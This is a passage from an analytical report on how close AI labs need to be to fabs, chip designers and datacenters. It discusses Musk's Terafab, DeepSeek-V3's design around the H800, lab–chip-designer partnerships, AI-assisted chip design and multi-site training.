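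Gelsinger and TSMC therefore agree that process research belongs near the first fab, but disagree about whether the United States needs both. The history of GlobalFoundries, which has a large fab in New York State, gives some support to Gelsinger's view. In 2014 the company licensed a 14 nm process from Samsung and used it to make good chips for years. It improved the process to 12 nm, then gave up on 7 nm in 2018 because of the cost. The license let it run a modern factory but did not provide the next generation of the process, though a richer company might have kept going.

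But his argument is about leading in chipmaking, and he doesn't claim that chip designers or AI researchers need the same thing. Nvidia gets TSMC's newest processes without having any of the research nearby.

A designer without its own fab still needs the foundry's goodwill. In 2021 Intel's CEO, Pat Gelsinger, said publicly that Taiwan was "not a stable place". TSMC had been giving Intel a 40% discount on wafers, and Reuters later reported that TSMC withdrew it after his remarks. TSMC could treat a customer in Hsinchu the same way, so the risk comes more from relying on one supplier than from distance.

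### Terafab

Elon Musk's companies plan to put more of the chain in one place than anyone else has. SpaceX and Tesla are building Terafab, a complex in Grimes County, Texas, where they want to make, package and test logic chips and memory. *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) gives the planned size as 100 million square feet, more than five times the floor space of the world's largest building. The first phase is expected to cost $16.8 billion. Each year, the companies want to produce enough chips to use a terawatt of power, about 50 times the world's current annual output, which Musk put at about 20 gigawatts (Sherwood News, *Musk's Terafab might be his most technically difficult challenge yet*).

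Terafab won't do its own process research, at least at first. Intel will license its 14A process to the project, and Musk's team will build and run the plant (HardverFokusz.hu, *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít*, 2026). TSMC won't license its technology but has discussed helping to build and maintain the plant in return for leasing space there. Musk has denied that TSMC would take over the project (Shilov, *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*, October 2026). Tesla is to run a pilot line, and SpaceX is to run high-volume production.

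Terafab was at the permit and groundbreaking stage as of early December 2026, according to *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026). The team has reportedly started ordering equipment from ASML and other suppliers. Intel has committed to high-volume production of 14A only from 2028, so Terafab probably can't make large numbers of these chips before then.

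Terafab's goal is hard to believe. The $16.8 billion for the first phase is less than the $20 billion to $30 billion that one efficient advanced fab costs. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* suggests that the full plan would take more than 150 fabs and trillions of dollars. ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, sold 48 of them in 2025. A much smaller Terafab could still be useful.

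Terafab's backers mostly argue that it is needed to increase chip supply. Its website says the project will close the gap between today's chip production and future demand. Mujtaba reports in *Elon Musk Tells TSMC's CEO That Terafab Wouldn't Exist* that Musk said the project wouldn't exist if TSMC could keep up with his orders. Musk has also said that his companies will stay TSMC customers.

At the launch Musk also said that with masks, chips and tests all in one building, engineers would have "an incredibly fast recursive loop for improving the chip design". How much time this saves depends on how much of the cycle is spent on shipping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new masks take 3 weeks, wafer processing takes 12, and packaging and testing take 4, for a total of 133 days. Three two-day shipments would add 6 days, so one building would save about 4%. Running test wafers ahead of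 all others would save 42 days if it halved the processing time.

An owner can give that order from any distance, and foundries also sell faster processing to their customers. So Musk would gain speed mainly by controlling the fab's schedule. Designers may not be ready to use the extra speed, either. A commentator on SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, argues that companies take longer to design complex AI chips on the newest processes than TSMC and Intel take to build fabs.

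The project's applications for tax relief also suggest that the exact location matters little. They state that Terafab would probably leave Texas without the relief, and they name Arizona as an alternative. Companies seeking tax breaks have an incentive to say this, but the claim would be hard to believe if the fab had to be near a particular group of engineers.

Terafab's chips have only a loose connection to frontier AI research. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* reports that they are intended for Tesla's robots and self-driving cars, and for datacenters that SpaceX wants to put in space. The robot and car chips will run finished models, so a faster design loop for them would not directly help anyone train a better model.

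### What if AI speeds up chipmaking?

Owning fabs could become more valuable if AI starts to improve chips quickly. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organization Forethought examine this possibility in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. They describe three loops that could drive it, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips and chipmaking technology, or helps build more fabs and produce more chips.

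The software loop needs no new hardware, so it could start sooner and run faster. The loops that involve chips would start more gradually because factories and equipment take time to build, but the paper argues that they could eventually become very fast. It also argues that progress from software alone would tend to concentrate power in one company or country, while progress from all three loops would spread it across many countries and industries. An AI lab can run the software loop by itself, but for the other two loops it needs TSMC, ASML, the memory makers and their suppliers.

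Fab owners might gain if AI speeds up chip design. Suppose a new chip takes 24 months to design and another 12 to fabricate, test and bring to a good yield. If AI makes design ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total falls from 36 months to 14.4, and the fab's share of the time rises from a third to 83%. Designers would then compete for test wafers, and the foundry could charge more for them or decide whose design to run first.

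Foundries also hold information that would help train AI for chip design. *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis* points to the forty years of customers' tape-outs that TSMC has stored or can get. A company that trained a model on all of them might be able to automate much of the work that American designers do now. Something similar happened more slowly to American computer brands, whose contractors moved from assembly into design. But TSMC's customers send it their designs because it doesn't compete with them, and it would risk losing most of its business if it used those designs against them.

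The gains could also go to the companies that supply the AI. Nvidia sells software that uses its chips to speed up the calculations needed for masks, and in 2024 it announced that TSMC was putting the software into production. A frontier lab could likewise sell TSMC a model that finds the causes of defects. TSMC would have the data and the machines, the lab would have the better model, and either could refuse to cooperate until it got a good price.

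AI might even make distance matter less. A model trained on years of a fab's sensor readings and repair records might capture some of the process engineers' tacit knowledge and make the process easier to copy to another country. Someone would still have to run the experiments on real wafers, and a model alone can't shorten the weeks that a wafer spends in the fab. If chip design becomes much faster, AI labs will care more about getting priority at the fab than about how far away it is.

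## How closely must AI researchers work with chip designers?

AI researchers work with finished chips and sometimes with the people who designed them, but rarely with the fabs that make them. If distance from hardware weakens AI research, some of the damage should appear in labs that get less out of their chips because they have little contact with the designers.

Co-design can mean fitting a new model to an existing chip or influencing a chip that doesn't exist yet, and the two require different amounts of contact with chip designers. Fitting a model to an existing chip takes detailed knowledge of that chip, which a lab can work out for itself. To influence a future chip, a lab has to design one or persuade a chip company to take its advice.

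### Fitting a model to a finished chip

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, trained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which it had no part in designing. The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the lab designed the model around the chip's limits.

Memory was one limit. Labs usually train models with 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers halves the memory needed to store them and speeds up the arithmetic, but rounding errors build up, partly because Nvidia's H800 chip drops digits when it adds long lists of 8-bit products. DeepSeek kept the errors small by giving each small block of numbers its own scaling factor. In trials on two smaller models, accuracy fell by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. Nvidia hadn't designed the H800 for this method,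 so the chip lost time moving data between processing units to apply the factors.

Memory also limits how fast a trained model can generate text. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and refers back to all the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. To avoid repeating work, it stores numbers for each earlier token, and fetching them takes longer than the arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 learns to compress these numbers to about 70 kilobytes per token, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B stores 516 kilobytes.

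To save computation, DeepSeek divided most of the model into small networks called "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. Training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B needs, although Llama has fewer parameters.

The drawback is that the experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them. To comply with an American export rule, Nvidia had cut the H800's direct links to neighboring chips from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. The Chinese company DeepSeek responded by sorting its model's 256 experts into eight groups, putting each group on one server, and designing the model so that each token goes to at most four servers.

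Hardware limits ruled out some ideas. Zhao and colleagues tested a number format that stores logarithms, which was more accurate than ordinary 8-bit numbers. They dropped it because the H800 chip was slow at converting between formats, which could add 50% to 100% overhead to sending data.

They also calculated how much a faster network would help a model like theirs. Suppose each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as about 7,000 numbers, at one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Over a network card that carries 50 gigabytes a second, this takes

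$$\frac{(1+2)\times 32\times 9\times 7{,}000\ \text{bytes}}{50\ \text{GB/s}} = 120.96\ \mu\text{s}.$$

If computing takes as long as communicating, each of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers needs 241.92 microseconds. One token then takes 14.76 milliseconds, so a user gets at most about 67 tokens a second. Nvidia's GB200 system links 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes a second, which cuts communication to 6.72 microseconds per layer. A token then takes 0.82 milliseconds, and the limit rises to about 1,200 tokens a second.

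Both speeds are theoretical. The gain is 18-fold only because the link is 18 times faster, and in practice attention often takes more time than communication. Still, the calculation gives an idea of how much good software can make up for. DeepSeek also trained the model to guess an extra token ahead and check the guess afterward, which made it 1.8 times as fast. That is a big gain for software, but far less than the faster links might provide. DeepSeek lacked those links because of export rules, which closer contact with Nvidia's engineers wouldn't have changed.

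DeepSeek's success suggests that a lab doesn't need to be close to the designers of its chips. Zhao and colleagues credit close collaboration between the lab's own algorithm researchers and infrastructure engineers. But this is DeepSeek's own account, and nobody knows how much better the model would have been with Nvidia's help.

American labs also do without such help. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the news site Semafor that the company had hired engineers who could reverse-engineer Nvidia's GPUs to find their instruction set, the low-level commands that control the chip. Nvidia tries to hide these commands from competitors. Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco are about an hour's drive from Nvidia's, so the obstacle was secrecy rather than distance.

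### Influencing the next chip

Zhao and colleagues also published requests for future chips to add 8-bit products more precisely, compress data in hardware before sending it, and have network hardware in the same package as the processor. They note that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips already support scaling factors for small blocks of numbers. Nvidia designed Blackwell before the paper appeared, so it must have learned of this need some other way.

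A lab with more influence can make such requests earlier, which matters because chips take so long to develop. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from universities and companies including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, notes that AI changes over months and hardware over years. *Inside Amazon’s stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet* (Goldman, 2025) gives a lead time of 18 to 36 months for new AI chips, based on an interview with Nafea Bshara, co-founder of Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that designs Trainium chips. Designers therefore have to guess what models will need two or three years ahead, and the labs building those models can help them do so.

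**Anthropic and Amazon.** The relationship began in 2022, when Anthropic asked to try a first-generation Trainium chip. Annapurna, Amazon's chip design unit, usually asks customers what they plan to build so that it can guide them. Anthropic just wanted the chip. Within a weekend it sent back a report on its tests, which had found a flaw in the compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip. Annapurna fixed the problems as Anthropic kept testing.

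Amazon now says the two engineering teams communicate "on an almost daily basis". They discuss small software improvements as well as the architecture of future Trainium chips. Amazon also agreed to open its instruction set to Anthropic, which Brown called a key benefit of switching to Trainium2. At the end of 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 3.5 ran 60% faster on Trainium2 after optimization.

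Amazon has an interest in making its work with Anthropic sound successful. According to internal documents first reported by Business Insider and cited by Semafor, Amazon's largest cloud customers used Trainium 0.5% as much as Nvidia's GPUs in 2023, before Trainium2 became available. The chips may have been hard to use without the kind of attention Anthropic received, but customers may also have stayed with Nvidia because they already had software for its chips.

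Google designs its own AI chips and owns Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, describes two chips that Google designed with DeepMind, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i mainly for inference. Vahdat says that the needs of particular models determined the chips' specifications. For example, engineers sized the 8i's on-chip memory to hold the numbers that models store for attention.

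DeepSeek had tackled the same problem by shrinking what the model stores. The gains from the two approaches multiply. If the 8i used all 384 megabytes of its on-chip memory for this data, one chip could hold what a model like Llama 3.1 405B stores for about 750 tokens, or what one like DeepSeek-V3 stores for about 5,500. A lab that controls both the chip and the model can decide how much to rely on each approach.

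Google also rearranged the network for models with expert layers, in which any chip may need to send data to any other. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) compares layouts for 1,024 chips. Google's earlier designs arrange the chips in an 8 by 8 by 16 grid whose edges wrap around. The farthest chip is halfway along each side, so a message needs 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps to reach it. The 8i's layout has more long-distance links, and a message needs at most seven steps. DeepSeek couldn't redesign its chips' connections, so it had to limit where its tokens went.

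**OpenAI.** OpenAI (2026) announced its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. OpenAI designed the architecture, and its chip team consulted the company's AI researchers. Broadcom turned the architecture into a design that a fab could make, and the Canadian manufacturer Celestica contributed the boards and server racks. OpenAI says the work took nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who visited OpenAI's labs, give a figure of about 16 months, counting from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024.

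OpenAI planned to begin using the chip at the end of 2026, about 30 months after that hiring began. This is within Bshara's range, even though OpenAI considers its nine-month design cycle a record. A lab that wants to influence a chip's design still has to give its input years before it can use the chip.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems at peak output, across three openly available models and based on the chips' rated power. Nvidia's Rubin chips may narrow the gap.

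Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia and others because Jalapeño isn't designed for training. But faster inference can help research. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model generates huge numbers of answers and learns from their scores. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating those answers a critical bottleneck. Google designed the 8i for post-training as well as for serving users.

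### Shared offices, shared ownership or contracts?

The four labs have very different relationships with the designers of their chips:

| Lab and chip | Where the lab is | Where the chip's designers are | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Nvidia H800 | Hangzhou and Beijing | Nvidia, based in Santa Clara with teams in many countries | Customer with no say in the design |
| Anthropic, Amazon Trainium | San Francisco | Austin, Texas, and Israel | Long-term contract, and Amazon owns a stake |
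| Google DeepMind, Google TPU | London and the San Francisco Bay Area | Mostly the Bay Area, with help from outside firms | Same company |
| OpenAI, Jalapeño | San Francisco | OpenAI's own team in San Francisco, and Broadcom, based in Palo Alto | Own staff, and a contract with Broadcom |

TSMC makes all four chips, mostly in Taiwan. TechNews' *OpenAI 首款 AI 推理晶片「Jalapeño」亮相，攜手博通設計、台積電生產* (2026) names it as the manufacturer of Jalapeño.

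Anthropic's case shows that the teams don't need to share an office. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, about 2,400 kilometers from Austin, where Annapurna's engineers start up new chips on test boards, repair them under microscopes and stress-test servers. Anthropic can tell Annapurna remotely what is slowing down its training runs. Brown told Semafor in 2025 that he had been training large models for about ten years and had never visited a datacenter.

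Time differences can make it inconvenient for AI labs to work with distant chip designers. Austin is two hours ahead of San Francisco, so teams in the two cities share most of the working day. Taiwan is 15 or 16 hours ahead, so daily calls with a designer there would require someone to work odd hours. Labs and chip designers could manage that, as companies in other industries do, but they might talk less often.

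Common ownership isn't essential either, since Anthropic tested Trainium before Amazon invested in the company. Two people familiar with the matter told Semafor that Anthropic's agreement to use the chips was separate from the investment. But money probably helps keep the relationship close. Amazon had already invested $8 billion when it announced another $5 billion and up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Few labs can promise that much, and a small lab with the same ideas might not get to talk with chip designers every day.

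Ownership lets Google set the specifications of a chip and a model together without negotiating a contract. Anthropic shares its chip designers with Amazon's other customers and has to learn to use several kinds of chips, which Brown called "a huge cost". In August 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was building its own chip team. The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* reports that the company plans to design hardware and models together but will keep using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

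Labs may be designing their own chips because contracts aren't enough, but they also have simpler reasons. Axios lists lower costs, growing demand and less reliance on Nvidia. Industry sources told The Next Web that designing an AI chip costs roughly $500 million, which a company can recover quickly if it would otherwise spend tens of billions on other firms' chips.

None of these cases has a proper comparison. The labs with the closest ties to chip designers also have the most money and some of the best researchers, so their models might lead even without those ties. The closest thing to a test is the 60% speedup on Trainium2, but that measures how much optimization helped one finished model, and Anthropic might have achieved some of it alone.

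### Do AI researchers need the fab too?

In these cases, labs and designers talked almost entirely about the chip's architecture or software: the number of bits, the amount of on-chip memory, the network layout, the instruction set and compiler flaws. A process engineer in Taiwan would have had little to add. The fab does limit how much memory fits on a chip, but designers can find that limit in the foundry's design files.

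DeepSeek's experience suggests that being near a fab doesn't help AI researchers much. Its headquarters in Hangzhou are only about 600 kilometers from TSMC's in Hsinchu, far closer than any American lab's, but it had slower versions of the chips American labs used and couldn't buy as many. Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that the company used just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints." DeepSeek has since worked with Huawei on chips made in China.

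The choice of fab also seems fairly separate from co-design. Liu reports in *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* that Anthropic had already started early work on its chip when it held talks about manufacturing it with Samsung, which has fabs in South Korea and Texas. If a lab could only do good research next to its fab, it would presumably choose the fab first.

AI researchers could come to need closer work with chip designers. Chen and colleagues want AI to become 1,000 times more efficient within ten years, and they expect much of the gain to come from densely stacking memory and processors. They argue that engineers should develop materials, devices, chips and algorithms together. Heat and defects inside such a stack might determine how often a model can read its memory, and model designers would then have to consider how the fab builds the stack.

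Even then, chip designers could probably translate the fab's limits into rules for AI researchers, as they do now. For example, Zhao and colleagues' request to put network hardware in the same package would change the packaging, but a lab would only need to know the speed and cost of the result. *AI+HW 2035* is also a plan for the future, so it can't show that closer integration with fabs will work. Its many authors include an engineer from the memory maker SK Hynix but nobody from TSMC.

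### Can AI take over the designers' work?

Labs may need less contact with chip designers if AI can do some of the designers' work. OpenAI says its models explored designs for the Jalapeño chip, shortened the testing cycle and improved the circuits that do arithmetic, which let engineers fit more computing power on the chip. A 15-person team at Anthropic uses Claude in its chip engineering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026).

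AI also helps with the software that makes a model run well on a particular chip. OpenAI used its coding tools to get three models running fast on Jalapeño within two months, though it hadn't originally planned to support them. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. If AI can do this for other chips, the burden that Brown complained about will shrink, and labs will be freer to switch suppliers. Jalapeño may be an unusually easy case, though, because OpenAI knows everything about the chip and designed it so that AI could program it.

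*Learning to Formulate* (Ding and Shang, 2026) describes one way AI might design chips and software together. An AI agent writes down the available choices and the conditions they must meet. A mathematical solver then searches for the best combination, and other programs check that the result is correct and measure how fast it runs.

To improve the chip, the system tries relaxing each hardware limit, such as the amount of fast memory, by one step and finds the best software for each changed chip. It keeps the change that saves the most time for the chip area it uses, then repeats the process.

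In a simulation with a small language model, improving only the software cut the processor cycles in the slowest task to 93.4% of the starting figure. Changing the chip as well, within the same limit on chip area, cut them to 42.8%, making the joint design about 2.2 times as fast as the best software-only design. In a related simulation, one way of splitting up the calculation was slower on the original chip but became part of the best design once the chip's memory also changed. Engineers working on the software separately would have rejected it, which is a good argument for designing software and chips together in general.

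The evidence is limited. The model had only half a billion parameters, nobody built the chip, and the tasks with longer inputs relied on extrapolation. Ding and Shang tested the parts of their system in separate studies and haven't yet run all of it on a single design.

*CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) went further in testing. In its system, AI agents write processor designs and standard industry tools check them. When a design fails a test or is too slow, the agent gets the results and tries again. The agents made an open-source processor faster by adding features, without exceeding its limits on size or clock speed. The improved design correctly ran a standard test suite of more than 25 trillion instructions. The processor was a general-purpose one rather than an AI chip, and these tests also took place before any manufacturing.

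Work like this may turn some of the designers' tacit knowledge into software. An experienced engineer can sense which part of a design is likely to be too slow, but an agent that can test hundreds of designs in parallel may not need that intuition. The knowledge then becomes easy to copy, and a lab could use it anywhere.

But labs still pay a lot for experience. Anthropic advertises jobs on its chip team at $320,000 to $485,000 a year and asks for people who have personally helped bring a chip to production. Despite its use of AI, OpenAI hired a team and relied on Broadcom to turn its architecture into a design that TSMC could manufacture.

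AI is also limited to learning from the information people give it. Foundries keep their process files secret, and Cui and colleagues run their agents in isolated environments partly so that a model can't read files it shouldn't see. Process files, like the custom ​tape-outs that TSMC has stored, can help AI design chips only as far as the foundry allows.

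## Must datacenters be near the people who train models on them?

Once an AI chip is running in a datacenter, a lab can use it from anywhere with a good network connection. Some people still have to work in the building, and the chips have to be close to each other.

### Who has to be on site?

Builders, electricians and plumbers can't work remotely. Microsoft's Fairwater datacenter in Wisconsin contains 26.5 million pounds of structural steel. The Fairwater site in Atlanta has two floors, which puts the chips closer together. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that engineers had to find a way to support the second floor and route the cables and coolant pipes. When the servers arrive, technicians install the racks, connect power and cooling, and test the cables.

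After that, parts keep failing. When Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs in 2024, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. That is about once every three hours, or roughly once per 50,000 hours of GPU time. Hardware faults caused 78% of the interruptions, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Meta's newer Prometheus cluster had about one interruption per 47,000 hours of GPU time while training the Muse Wonder models (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, *Inside Prometheus*, 2026). At that rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes.

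A technician has to replace a broken part, but training doesn't need to wait for the repair. The training software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. When a server fails, the software swaps in a spare and restarts from the last checkpoint. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had about nine interruptions a day (assuming eight GPUs to a server), yet it spent 95% to 97% of its time training.

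Some repairs take much longer than a restart. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month and often needed the vendor to make the repair, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). A datacenter therefore needs spare servers on site and a reliable supply of parts, but it doesn't need AI researchers nearby.

Engineers can usually find faults remotely. Meta's monitoring software collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. When the company deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the software identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Silent errors, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting a fault, were harder to trace. Engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by silent errors to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of a model's 2 trillion parameters suddenly became enormous. The engineers worked out which server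 held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic software.

A smaller training run in South Korea also suggests that sharing data matters more than working in the same building. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a cluster of 504 GPUs that five organizations monitored together, including the lab, the cloud software company and Nvidia's Korean office. They found a storage bottleneck that appeared when the job used 60 servers but had not appeared in tests on two to four. Each team knew only part of the system, so none could have found the cause alone, even if it had been next to the machines.

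### How far are labs from their clusters?

Researchers launch a run from their own offices, watch its progress and change settings when something looks wrong. Several of the best-known American clusters are thousands of kilometers from the labs that use them:

| Lab | Cluster | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, San Francisco | Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 2,100 km |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX), Palo Alto | Colossus, Memphis, Tennessee | 2,900 km |
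| OpenAI, San Francisco | Microsoft's Fairwater, Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | 3,000 km |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | Amazon's Project Rainier, New Carlisle, Indiana | 3,100 km |
| Meta, Menlo Park | Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | 3,400 km |

Amazon says its Project Rainier cluster has nearly half a million Trainium2 chips, which Anthropic uses to train and run Claude.

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A command from San Francisco takes at least 16 milliseconds to reach Indiana, and the reply takes another 16. A person would barely notice this delay. Training also doesn't need human input between steps, so a researcher's distance from the cluster doesn't slow it down or change the results they see.

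### Why do the machines need to be close together?

Training consists of many thousands of steps. In each step, every group of chips processes a different part of the data and calculates a gradient, which is a list of how the model's parameters should change. The groups then combine their gradients, update the model and begin the next step, so one slow group delays all the others.

The time needed to combine gradients between two sites is roughly

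$$T = \frac{2D}{v} + \frac{M}{B},$$

where *D* is the distance between them, *v* is the speed of light in fiber, *M* is the amount of data each site sends and *B* is how much data the connection carries per second. Suppose the sites are 1,000 kilometers apart. The first term is 5 milliseconds each way, or 10 milliseconds in all. A normal step in Meta's large runs takes about 20 seconds, so the delay adds only 0.05%.

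The second term can be much larger. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient of a 2-trillion-parameter model takes up 4 terabytes. Sending it over a connection of 1 terabit per second takes 32 seconds, which is longer than the step. At 100 terabits per second it takes 0.32 seconds, or 1.6% of the step. For this kind of exchange, increasing bandwidth helps far more than reducing distance.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* extends the calculation to 23 hypothetical sites on a 4,800-kilometer network, training a model of 72 trillion parameters. The signal delay is 24 milliseconds, and sending the data takes about 190 more, even over a connection with 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. The exchange would take less than 5% of a five-second training step. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of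 the cost of building the datacenters.

These calculations assume one exchange per step, which works only if each site has a complete copy of the model. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips that share a copy must exchange results constantly as data passes through the model's layers. If those chips were 1,000 kilometers apart and had to wait for each other 1,000 times in a step (a number chosen for illustration), the waiting would add 10 seconds to the step. Labs therefore keep the chips that share a copy close together and put different copies in different buildings. Even on one campus, Salpekar and colleagues found delays 7 times as long between racks as within a rack, and 30 times as long between buildings.

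Two studies of training across 1,000 kilometers reached very different results. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, half near Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia. Training ran at more than 96% of its single-site speed, even though a signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip, about twice the minimum for that distance. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which training took about 26 times as long at 1,000 kilometers as at 0.3 kilometers, and recommends keeping sites 10 to 100 kilometers apart.

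The two results probably differ mainly because of how often the sites communicate. The simulation synchronized each layer separately, so the delay occurred repeatedly. Nvidia combined the gradients within each site first, then sent them across in pieces while the chips kept computing. Nvidia's result is better evidence of what is possible because it was measured on real machines, but the simulation shows what happens without such software. In the simulation, distance also slowed training more on faster chips, because they finished computing sooner and then sat idle. At 1,000 kilometers, training took about 4 times as long on Nvidia's older A100, compared with 26 times on the H100.

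Both companies have a commercial interest. Nvidia would benefit if customers filled many datacenters with GPUs, and Papavasileiou and colleagues, who recommend a faster type of fiber, work for the fiber maker Corning.

### Training across several sites in 2026

Companies are spreading clusters out mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect datacenters in different regions. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2024 that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already carrying out plans to train across several campuses.

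GeekWire reported that Microsoft opened Fairwater Atlanta in October 2025 and connected it to its Wisconsin site, roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) away. The network serves OpenAI and Microsoft's own AI team. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said training now takes several datacenters' worth of infrastructure. Microsoft says the sites work together on a single job. But according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, the most time-sensitive calculations stay within a rack or a site, and the long-distance network carries less urgent traffic.

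Reinforcement learning is easier to split across datacenters. Chips in one datacenter can train the model on answers that chips in another generate, and the two sites mostly exchange text and updated parameters. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test in which GPUs at the second site spent 7.8 seconds of a 68-second training step, or about 11%, waiting for new parameters. Copying the parameters in the background then eliminated most of this wait.

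Long connections also delay the signal telling a sender to slow down, so the network can drop some data from a distant site when it arrives during heavy local traffic. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) proposes holding the overflow at the receiving site, in buffers separate from the network switches, until the congestion clears. In the paper's tests, this shortened training steps by up to 14%.

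Google DeepMind developed Decoupled DiLoCo to make training sites depend less on each other. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before a central program merges the copies. The program doesn't wait for every site, so a failure at one doesn't stop the others. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided the model into 24 pieces and merged one piece at each step, which greatly reduced the data sent.

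In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the method kept the cluster doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training that could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained with the method scored about as well as conventionally trained ones.

In a separate test, Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections that carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). The model was small compared with Meta's largest, which have more than 100 times as many parameters.

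Companies still prefer to do their biggest training runs on machines that are close together. Meta's Prometheus has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in neighboring buildings and should eventually have about a million. Miller (2026), in *Google DiLoCo Seeks to Tap Idle Compute*, expects distributed training to supplement such clusters but not replace them. Epoch AI also thinks companies will prefer one large campus as long as they can find enough power for it, because long-distance networks add points of failure and require more permits. It expects them to choose several sites only above about 10 gigawatts.

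### What if the cluster is in another country?

Researchers can use a foreign cluster much as they would a domestic one. In May 2025 OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The site is about 13,000 kilometers from San Francisco, so a signal takes at least 130 milliseconds to make the round trip. That delay might annoy someone typing commands, but it wouldn't slow a training run that stays inside the cluster. OpenAI presented the project largely as a way to serve users in the region, so it may do little frontier training. Later that year, xAI and the Saudi company Humain announced plans for a 500-megawatt datacenter in Saudi Arabia.

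Chinese companies have gone abroad to use better chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian datacenters. American export controls mostly did not stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's best chips outside China.

The Wall Street Journal had described a more improvised version that June. A Chinese company had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia, and its engineers flew there with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet would have taken too long. They needed to travel once, to deliver the data, and a faster connection would have saved them the trip.

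Legal and physical control of the datacenter is a harder problem than distance. The host government can cut off the electricity, order the operator to shut out a customer or stop equipment from leaving the country. In July 2025, for example, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting American AI chips. A Chinese company renting computing capacity there depends on Malaysia's government and on Washington, which can change the rules for the chips. An American lab in the Gulf depends on its host and on continued American permission to send chips. Moving researchers closer to the datacenter would not reduce these risks.

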